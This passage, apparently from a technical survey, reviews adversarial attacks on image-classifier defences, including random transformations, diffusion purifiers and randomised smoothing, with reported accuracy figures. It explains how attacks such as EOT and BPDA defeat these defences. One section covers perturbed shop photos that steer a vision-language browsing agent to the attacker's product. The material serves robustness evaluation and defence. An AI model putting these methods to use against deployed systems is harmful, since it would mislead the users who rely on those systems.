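This cosine is close to zero if $\mu$ is tiny, in which case no small change helps the attacker much on average. It is also close to zero if $\mu$ is useful but hidden by noise, in which case the attacker only needs more draws or more steps. For example, if $V$ is 2,400 times $\|\mu\|^2$, 40 draws give a cosine of 0.016, but 2,400 draws would give 0.5.

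### Stand-ins that couldn't move pixels far enough

A third possibility is that the attacker's gradients were wrong. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. BaRT's code was not public, so they rebuilt the defence with advice from its designers. They attacked it in 40 steps on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255.

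Some of BaRT's transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Raff and colleagues had handled this with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computing gradients through the imitation. They did this for most of the transformations, including many that have exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the alternatives:

| Gradients used in the attack | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
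|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Attacks that used the learned stand-ins did worse than attacks that treated the transformations as doing nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it. BaRT's random zoom can cut 50 pixels off an edge of a 224-pixel-wide picture before enlarging the rest, which moves some pixels much further than that. The stand-ins had also learned from unaltered pictures, but in the attack they received pictures that other transformations had already altered. Because BaRT applies its transformations in a chain, one bad stand-in can spoil the whole gradient.

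An accuracy of 25% is well above zero, and later in 2022 *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still described BaRT as one of the few defences that had held up against tailored attacks. But in Guesmi and Shafique's tests in *DRIFT* (2025), BaRT kept at most 11% accuracy on each of four ImageNet networks, against attacks with a budget of only 4 levels.

### From 70.8% to 6.3%

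BaRT's designers had set the strengths of their transformations by eye, so a better-tuned version might have been stronger. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built their own defence from 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and searched automatically for the strengths and probabilities that gave the most robustness. Then they attacked it on Imagenette with a budget of 16 levels, and on the small CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8:

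| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Plain EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Plain EOT made the Imagenette defence look strong even though its gradients were exact. The improved attack differs in three ways. First, it averages the network's raw class scores over the draws and then maximises the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one, so every draw counts equally. Plain EOT averages the usual loss, $-\log f(x)_y$, whose gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size $1 - f(x)_y$. A draw in which the network is 99.9% sure of the correct answer therefore gets a weight of 0.001, while one in which it is 10% sure gets 0.9. As a result, a few draws dominate the average and make it noisy.

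Second, when computing gradients, the attack gives less weight to some of the network's internal paths, which helps perturbations transfer between models. Transfer matters because the defence will use transformations that the attacker never sampled. Third, the attack uses momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones and noise cancels out. Momentum alone brought accuracy down to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum brought it down to 51%. All three were needed to reach 6.3%.

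Sitawarin and colleagues explain these gains by gradient variance. For a simplified (smooth and convex) problem, the error after $T$ steps with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Once the second term dominates, halving the noise helps as much as taking four times as many steps. In their measurements, attacks with less gradient variance were also stronger. The improved attack still needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

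AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, did even worse than plain EOT. It usually stops attacking an image after the first wrong answer, which a random defence may give by chance. Its mode for random models left accuracy on Imagenette at 88.6%, almost as high as with no attack.

### Averaging the right thing

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that an attack's success can depend on what the attacker averages. They examined thirteen defences, including Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's outputs. Its designers had tested it by making several complete perturbations and averaging them, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead took the gradient through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5%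 of the same network without the defence.

Another of the thirteen defences adds noise to a picture and raises an alarm if the network's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers had tested it with EOT, but their attack made the network unusually confident, which made the altered pictures detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered pictures to match the scores of an ordinary picture from a different class, and used EOT to keep those scores steady under noise. This fooled the network every time and never set off the alarm. They concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't depend on it in a principled way.

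### Does adversarial training help?

A defender could also train the network on adversarial examples made for the random defence. When Sitawarin and colleagues did this, accuracy under their attack rose from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette and from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training without random transformations gave 37.1% and 45.3%, so adding randomness lowered accuracy on both datasets.

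They blame the attack used during training, which took 50 steps, five times the usual number but far fewer than the thousand or more that a strong attack on this defence needs. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect with ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. When combined with adversarial training, ME-Net kept 32% accuracy under their attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%.

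### Too little randomness to need EOT

Many random defences could have been broken with simpler attacks. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took defences that others had broken with EOT and attacked them using plain PGD, with a single random draw per step. The earlier attack on random resizing and padding used 30,000 gradient computations per picture, but 200 were enough. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, PGD succeeded on 99% of pictures with 1,000 computations each.

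This doesn't contradict the earlier failures of PGD, because in those tests the attacker left out the transformation. Here the attacker includes it and draws a new random version at each step, which amounts to EOT with one sample. If the attack takes many small steps, it averages over the draws.

Taking several random draws per step helps the attacker only when the defence is very random. Gao and colleagues compared two targeted attacks on a defence that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of a pixel value. Each attack used 1,000 gradient computations. The attack with 100 steps of ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, and the attack with 1,000 steps of one draw succeeded 34.8% of the time.

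### Learning to ignore the defence

Stronger randomness makes the network start to misclassify ordinary pictures. Defenders usually fix this by training the network on transformed pictures until it recognises them. But once the network gives the same answer with and without the transformation, it is as easy to attack as it was before.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sees a single number $x$. For class $+1$, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 1, and for class $-1$ a bell curve centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier simply checks whether $x$ is positive. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that $\sigma = 1$ and that the attacker may shift $x$ by 0.5:

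| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, threshold still at 0 | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, threshold moved to 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defence, threshold at 1, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, shown in the last column, the defence helps most in the second row, where the classifier has not adapted to it. Moving the threshold, which represents retraining, recovers some accuracy but reduces robustness. The majority vote cancels the effect of the random numbers and restores the undefended classifier exactly. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robustness always falls as the classifier learns to ignore the defence.

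Accuracy under attack, shown in the middle column, never rises above its undefended level and is lowest in the row where the defence appears to work best. A larger share of the correct answers survives the attack in that row only because the defence has already made many of the fragile ones wrong.

Real networks behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette pictures. Training the network on transformed pictures raised its ordinary accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When they used strong noise instead of BaRT, targeted attacks almost never worked before this training but worked much more often after it. The proof covers only the one-number example, though, and nobody has shown that every random defence faces the same trade-off.

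### What randomness still costs the attacker

Randomness does make attacks take more computing time. BaRT takes a few hundred milliseconds per picture, while NVIDIA says running all the attacks against it took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a server with several graphics processors.

The extra effort matters most to a black-box attacker with a limited number of queries. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues say that randomness helps in this case, but they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers. The black-box benefit can also be small. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested a query-based attack that repeats each query up to ten times and averages the answers. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. The paper's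 own defence, which randomises the model's output scores, resisted the attack better.

Random answers can also help an attacker. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of error, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer.

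Some designers still rely mainly on increasing the work an attacker must do. *MOAT* (2026) protects image models against inputs meant to slow them down, and combines random resizing with rounding to make adaptive attacks harder. The paper acknowledges that more randomness would increase the attacker's work further but could lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Defences that make the gradients disagree

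The newest random defences try to make the gradients from different draws point in different directions. Guesmi and Shafique place four small trainable filters in front of an ImageNet network and train them so that the gradients through different filters are as close to perpendicular as possible. Under EOT attacks with a budget of 4 levels, four networks kept 48% to 57% accuracy. When the filters were not trained for perpendicular gradients, PGD with EOT reduced accuracy to below 10%.

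Their theorem covers a perturbation made for one filter and tested on the others, but an attacker can target all four at once. If the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum makes half as much progress on each filter as a step made for that filter alone. To a first approximation, the defence then only halves the attacker's budget, to 2 levels. With that budget, even Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack halved the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3. So either the filters add some robustness in another way, or the 40-step attacks in the test were too weak.

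In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) add small modules to an adversarially trained network and keep its original weights fixed. They train the modules on noisy pictures and smooth each noisy picture before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 levels, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.0% to 76.1%, close to the 82.3% without an attack.

In a version without the smoothing, the gradients from different noise draws were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00095. By the formula above, the attacker would need roughly 1,000 draws per step to make the useful part of the gradient as large as the noise. Ye and colleagues tested up to 30, and this version's accuracy was still falling, from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. With the smoothing, accuracy levelled off at about 80%.

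They also ran a black-box attack called Square, which left accuracy at 75.7%, slightly lower than under AutoAttack and clearly lower than the 79.6% under white-box PGD. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Their gradient attacks took 20 to 100 steps, and they ran AutoAttack in its mode for random models, which had little effect on Sitawarin and colleagues' defence before a better attack broke it. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on DIGN yet.

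*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy for a different random model, 76.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. It warns that tests easily overestimate random defences. Square, a black-box attack, was less effective than the white-box attacks, as it should be. But the paper's PGD test used only five draws per step, and the accuracy of DIGN without smoothing fell six points when the number of draws rose from 5 to 30.

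## Can a generative model clean the image first?

Cropping, rounding and compression work the same way on a photograph of a turtle as on random static. A generative model has learned from many examples what real pictures look like, so it might separate the picture from the attack better. Almost no possible combinations of pixel values look like photographs, so one can think of natural images as a thin surface in a very large space. On this view, the attacker's perturbation pushes an image off the surface, and purification moves it back before it reaches the classifier.

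### Back onto the surface

PixelDefend, one of the seven ICLR 2018 defences with obfuscated gradients, uses a network that assigns a probability to every picture. It searches for the most probable picture within the perturbation budget of the input, choosing pixel values greedily, and classifies that picture instead. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients vanish over such a long computation and take too much computing power to calculate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 9% with BPDA, which avoids this problem by computing gradients as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

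Defense-GAN enforces the idea more strictly. It has a generator $G$ that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a handwritten digit. For an input $x$, the defence searches for the closest picture that the generator can produce, and classifies that picture:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|, \qquad \text{answer} = c(G(z^*))$$

The classifier receives only generated digits. The defence's designers attacked it by backpropagating through the search for $z$, and they fooled its strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the perturbation. Such a low success rate for an unlimited attack is a warning sign of a bad gradient.

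Athalye, Carlini and Wagner searched among the generator's own pictures instead, for one that resembled the original digit but fooled the classifier. They minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. This succeeded for every digit, and the average change was only about 1.5 times as large as the one needed to fool the undefended classifier. So adversarial images also exist on the surface itself, and a perfect purifier would return them unchanged. This makes sense, because the generator learned what digits look like and not where the classifier makes mistakes.

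Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and usually stops at a picture slightly different from the input, which was enough to stop these examples from working. A second attack, which used BPDA on the search itself, succeeded 45% of the time. Some of the defence's remaining accuracy therefore comes from errors in its search, and improving the search could make the defence easier to attack.

### A long random walk

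Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, moved pictures towards the natural ones gradually. They trained a network $U$ to give natural images a low score, called energy. Their purifier repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy and adds a little random noise $Z_k$:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k$$

A long enough walk erases the details of the starting image, including the perturbation. An endless walk would erase the image's class too, so the method depends on the image staying near that class for thousands of steps. On CIFAR-10, walks of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

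With 1,500 steps, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.3% to 84.1%. Accuracy under an attack combining BPDA and EOT, with a budget of 8 levels, was 54.9%, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Hill and colleagues averaged 150 walks to confirm that an attack had succeeded. One evaluation of the test set took about two and a half days on four graphics cards.

Their measurements also give only weak support to the idea that adversarial images lie far from natural ones. The adversarial images had only marginally higher energy, so it is hard to determine from the energy how much a purifier should clean an image.

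### Add noise, then remove it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses such a model in four steps:

1. Choose a time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise to the input $x'$.
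3. Run the denoiser back from $t^*$ to 0 in many small steps, with a little fresh noise at each.
4. Classify the result.

The second step is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,n$$

where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to almost 0 as $t^*$ rises. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, $t^* = 0.1$ means multiplying the picture by 0.95 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about 41 levels out of 255, or five times a perturbation budget of 8 levels. The noise drowns out faint detail, and the denoiser fills in new detail typical of the pictures it learned from.

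A larger $t^*$ adds more noise, which Nie and colleagues prove makes clean and adversarial pictures statistically more alike. But it also makes pictures of cats and turtles more alike, so with too much noise the denoiser may produce a different animal. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. Raising it further eventually lowered both.

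A second theorem limits how far the purified picture $\hat x$ can be from the clean picture $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \leq \|x'-x\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma S$$

Here $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, $C$ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and $S$ depends on the denoiser. The last two terms show the cost of too much noise. The first is the full perturbation, however much noise the defender adds, so the theorem doesn't show that purification removes any of it. At $t^* = 0.1$ on a CIFAR-10 picture, the middle term alone is more than seven times the largest perturbation that a budget of 8 levels allows. (Diffusion denoisers can also support a provable guarantee, but DiffPure doesn't have one.)

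The case for DiffPure therefore rested on experiments, and the first results were very good. Against AutoAttack with a budget of 8 levels, it kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same type adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels and a ResNet-50, it kept 40.9%, compared with 37.9%.

DiffPure also works with an existing classifier and doesn't have to be trained for a particular attack. In another CIFAR-10 test, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations kept 49% accuracy against them, but only 5% against an attack that bends the picture slightly. DiffPure kept 70% against the first attack and 55% against the second. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and couldn't handle changes of colour.

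### A gradient through a hundred steps

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking such a purifier: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes, whereas DiffPure may take 100. Such attacks can also be slow. One with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step would run a 100-step denoiser 4,000 times per picture, for a total of 400,000 denoising steps.

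Nie and colleagues had saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate pictures by solving a second equation instead of storing them. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated directly through a purifier with fewer steps, then tested the resulting pictures on the full defence. They could shorten the purifier because a denoiser can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones.

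On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and the same type of classifier, DiffPure's accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack on DiffPure | How the attacker got gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT | BPDA | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method (the original test) | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack | Directly, through a shortened purifier | 63.6% |
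| PGD with EOT | Directly, through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |

Adversarial training kept up to 66% accuracy under PGD and 63% under AutoAttack on this type of network, so DiffPure, which had been ahead, was now far behind. On ImageNet, DiffPure kept 38.7%, about the same as the best adversarially trained network, but Lee and Kim's attack used only 20 steps there.

Two related purifiers lost even more accuracy. ADP, which uses a random walk somewhat like Hill and colleagues', fell from 66.9% under BPDA to 33.5% with direct gradients. GDMP fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. Hill and colleagues' 54.9% was also measured under BPDA, so it may be too high.

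Results for GDMP show how misleading BPDA can be. GDMP steers the denoiser to keep its output similar to the input, which helps with ordinary pictures but also brings back some of the attack. Against attacks using direct gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without steering and only 6.9% with a stronger kind of steering. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74% and 76%.

Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained networks more robust, but Lee and Kim found that it made them less robust. One such network had a robust accuracy of 69.0% on its own, which fell to 58.2% behind a purifier with $t^* = 0.1$ and to 53.0% with $t^* = 0.2$.

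Lee and Kim then designed a better purifier, which cleans each picture eight times with increasing amounts of noise and averages the predictions from ten runs. It kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The attack could only use a shortened version of that process, so a more exact attack might lower the figure.

*ADBM* (2024) describes a more exact attack on DiffPure that uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. With 100 denoising steps, the attack left DiffPure at 45.8%, very close to Lee and Kim's figure.

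### How much did the randomness help?

In the original tests, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy with a random denoiser but only 39.9% with a deterministic one. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that randomness strengthens the defence. It could also mean that randomness weakened the attack, a concern that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions in its review of earlier evaluations.

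The later attacks mostly support the second explanation. Lee and Kim compared the random denoiser with DDIM, which normally adds no fresh noise while denoising. With direct gradients, accuracy was 44.8% for the random denoiser and 37.2% for DDIM at $t^* = 0.1$, and 50.4% and 51.3% at $t^* = 0.2$. *ADBM* gives 45.8% and 41.2%. These differences are all eight points or fewer, down from 31.

### An attack on one purifier works on others

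A defender may hope that the attacker won't know which purifier is in use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether an attack on one purifier also works on others, using ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4 levels. They ran PGD with EOT through a simple DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps, then gave the resulting pictures to eight other purifiers: five diffusion models, two blurring filters and JPEG compression.

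They also ran earlier attacks through the same DDIM purifier. DiffHammer (2024) combines the random runs differently from EOT, and DiffBreak (2025) limits how different the picture looks instead of how much each pixel changes. The table gives the share of pictures misclassified when defended by JPEG compression and by two of the diffusion purifiers. One of those purifiers, SSNI, estimates how much noise each picture needs.

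| Attack | JPEG | DiffPure | SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 19.4% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | 54.2% | 15.8% | 64.0% |
| DiffHammer | 65.8% | 47.2% | 73.2% |
| DiffBreak | 63.6% | 53.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffAttack | 78.4% | 60.0% | 87.0% |
| PGD with EOT through the short purifier | 82.2% | 63.6% | 91.2% |

The simple attack in the last row did best against all eight purifiers, with an average success rate of 79.5%. The paper reports 80.4% because it also counts the classifier without a purifier. The attack took 2.3 minutes per picture. These figures don't show how strong the other attacks are when they target a purifier directly, and DiffBreak is hard to compare with the rest because it uses a different limit.

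How well an attack transfers depends on the stand-in used to make it. Perturbations made to survive a blurring filter fooled DiffPure only 7% to 8% of the time, whereas those made to survive the DDIM purifier worked on blurring filters more than 94% of the time. A perturbation that survives the harsher treatment usually survives the milder one, so switching between purifiers at random would add little protection.

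Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to purifiers leaving sensitive regions in the same parts of a picture. The attack also transferred because every system in the test used the same classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The experiment shows that keeping the purifier secret adds little protection when the attacker knows the classifier. It did not test attackers who know neither.

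BPDA does so badly against diffusion purifiers partly because it assumes that a defence returns nearly the same picture it was given. Blurring and JPEG compression do this, but diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images.

### Shopping with a purifier

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers on a web-browsing agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to choose a requested product from a shop page showing five. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 levels, which is clearly visible, though people could still recognise the product. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

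The first attacker didn't know about the defence, but used EOT to make some of the perturbations survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The second knew the defence and attacked through it. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly:

| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, 16 levels | 39.6% | 12.1% |
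| Diffusion, $t^* = 0.2$ | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (20 pages) | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 25.0% | 10.0% |

Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that most strongly activate the model. This targeting made no clear difference, since accuracy against the first attacker was 84.2% without it. The total amount of noise mattered more. DiffCAP, which stops adding noise once its measure of the image stops changing much, did no better than the simple filters.

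The best diffusion purifiers did much better than JPEG or added noise, even against an attacker who knew about them. But Lin and colleagues describe the diffusion purifiers' results in the last column as upper bounds, and their checks suggest that the attack was too weak. It took 60 steps with two random draws each. On 20 pages, continuing to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy for the purifier with $t^* = 0.2$ from 95% to 80%. On ten pages, raising the attack budget from 8 to 24 levels barely changed accuracy for that purifier or for Divide-and-Conquer, which also suggests a weak attack.

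The purifiers have become more practical since DiffPure. Divide-and-Conquer with four denoising steps took about a second per run, compared with 46 seconds for the 200-step version, and protected the agent about as well against an attacker who didn't know about the purifier. It lowered accuracy on ordinary shop pages by only 3 points. Small text is more of a problem, especially when the purifier first shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, as its original version does. Accuracy on questions about text in photographs then fell by 36 points, compared with 4 at full resolution.

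### Can it remove a pattern painted on an object?

In a photograph of the 3D-printed turtle, the attacker's pattern is part of the scene, so the picture already lies on or near the surface of natural images. A good denoiser should therefore restore the pattern along with the rest of the shell. Adding enough noise would hide the pattern, but it might make the turtle unrecognisable before then.

There appears to be no published test of a diffusion purifier on photographs of an adversarial object. The shop pages come closest, because the perturbations were large and some were smooth, as patterns that survive a camera tend to be. Lin and colleagues tried a range of noise levels against the attacker who didn't know the defence:

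| $t^*$ | Accuracy lost on ordinary pages | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

These large perturbations needed two or three times as much noise as the $t^* = 0.1$ that DiffPure used for small ones on CIFAR-10. Even then, the purifiers did not remove the smooth patterns. By Lin and colleagues' measure, a median of 91% of a pattern's energy remained in the product photo after Divide-and-Conquer, and 62% after purification with $t^* = 0.4$. The agent usually chose correctly anyway, so a purifier can apparently disrupt a pattern without erasing it.

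Purifiers that first estimate how much cleaning a picture needs have particular trouble with smooth patterns. SSNI set almost the same noise level for a photo with a smooth pattern as for a clean one. On the shop pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on ordinary pages by the same amount kept 75.0%.

A printed sticker or painted shell is probably even harder to clean. On the shop pages, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most a quarter of its range, while paint can turn white into black. When Lin and colleagues raised the limit to half the range and let the attacker target the defence, accuracy fell to 30% with Divide-and-Conquer and 35% with $t^* = 0.2$, though they tested only ten pages. But their attacker could set every pixel of the photo exactly, which nobody can do with a real object in front of a camera.

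## Which input transformations come with a proof, and what do they prove?

The accuracy figures for random and generative defences were only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. A few transformations instead come with a proof that the model's answer cannot change when the perturbation is smaller than a given size, called the certified radius, or with a similar guarantee for stickers up to a certain size. These defences also add noise to the picture or hide part of it, but they don't rely on surprising the attacker.

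### A vote under noise

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If $c$ is any classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$\bar c(x) = \arg\max_i \; P\big(c(x+n) = i\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture before this answer changes. If the top class wins a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

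$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p = 0.99$ it gives 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is about 1.16.

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the original image. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$ without changing its shape. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a class that won 99% of the old cloud must still win much of the new one. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, on the side towards which the attacker is pushing. Even then, the top class keeps a share of at least

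$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of size 1 can lower it to 63%. The share can't fall to 50%, where the answer might change, until the perturbation reaches size 1.16.

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's gradients or on how the attacker found $\delta$. EOT would search for the perturbation that does best on average over the noise, and the formula limits how good that average can be. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the number of copies.

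Adding noise once to disrupt an attack gives no such guarantee. The single noisy copy may be one of the 1% that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and near the edge of the radius up to half of the copies may be wrong. A defender who doesn't count the votes also doesn't know $p$, so can't calculate a radius.

Voting doesn't always make a classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, the vote gives the same answers as the classifier alone, as the majority vote did in Gao and colleagues' one-number example. The certified radius is then the distance to the boundary between the classes, so smoothing measures the classifier's robustness without increasing it. Neural networks aren't linear, and in tests a smoothed network was substantially more robust than an ordinary one of the same type.

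Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the defender has to estimate $p$. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call provable defences often impractical because of computational demands like this. Classifying a picture without calculating its radius takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. With so few copies, the vote was too close to call for 12% of ordinary pictures, and the system gave no answer. An attacker can cause the system to give no answer with a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$.

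*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical. It instead scales up networks whose output provably changes only slowly with the input, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

### How small is a radius of 1.16?

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each by one level out of 255 has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.5, so a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover even this small change.

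A sticker is much further outside it. If the sticker changes 2% of the values by 0.5 each, its $\ell_2$ size is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.02 \times 150{,}528} \approx 27$$

which is more than twenty times the certified radius. To certify a radius of 27 with $p = 0.99$, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 12, or twelve times the full range of a pixel value. No classifier could recognise anything in such a picture.

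The proof is sound but does not cover the sticker, so the sticker may or may not work. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $R$ is the largest radius that follows from the vote alone, because for any larger perturbation some classifier with the same vote would change its answer, though a particular network might not.

### Removing the noise before the vote

Heavy noise also makes ordinary pictures harder to classify, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, its guarantee still holds when the denoiser and the existing classifier are treated as a single classifier.

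Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Unlike DiffPure, their defence counts the votes from thousands of runs. It removes the noise in one step instead of many, which was faster and more accurate. They suspect that further steps make the diffusion model fill in details that should be left to the classifier.

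The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method before 2022's diffusion denoiser | Diffusion denoiser | Diffusion denoiser, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
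| 3 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The diffusion denoiser was clearly better at small radii, but not at radii of 2 or 3. Some of its gain probably comes from its classifier, which is much larger than Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50.

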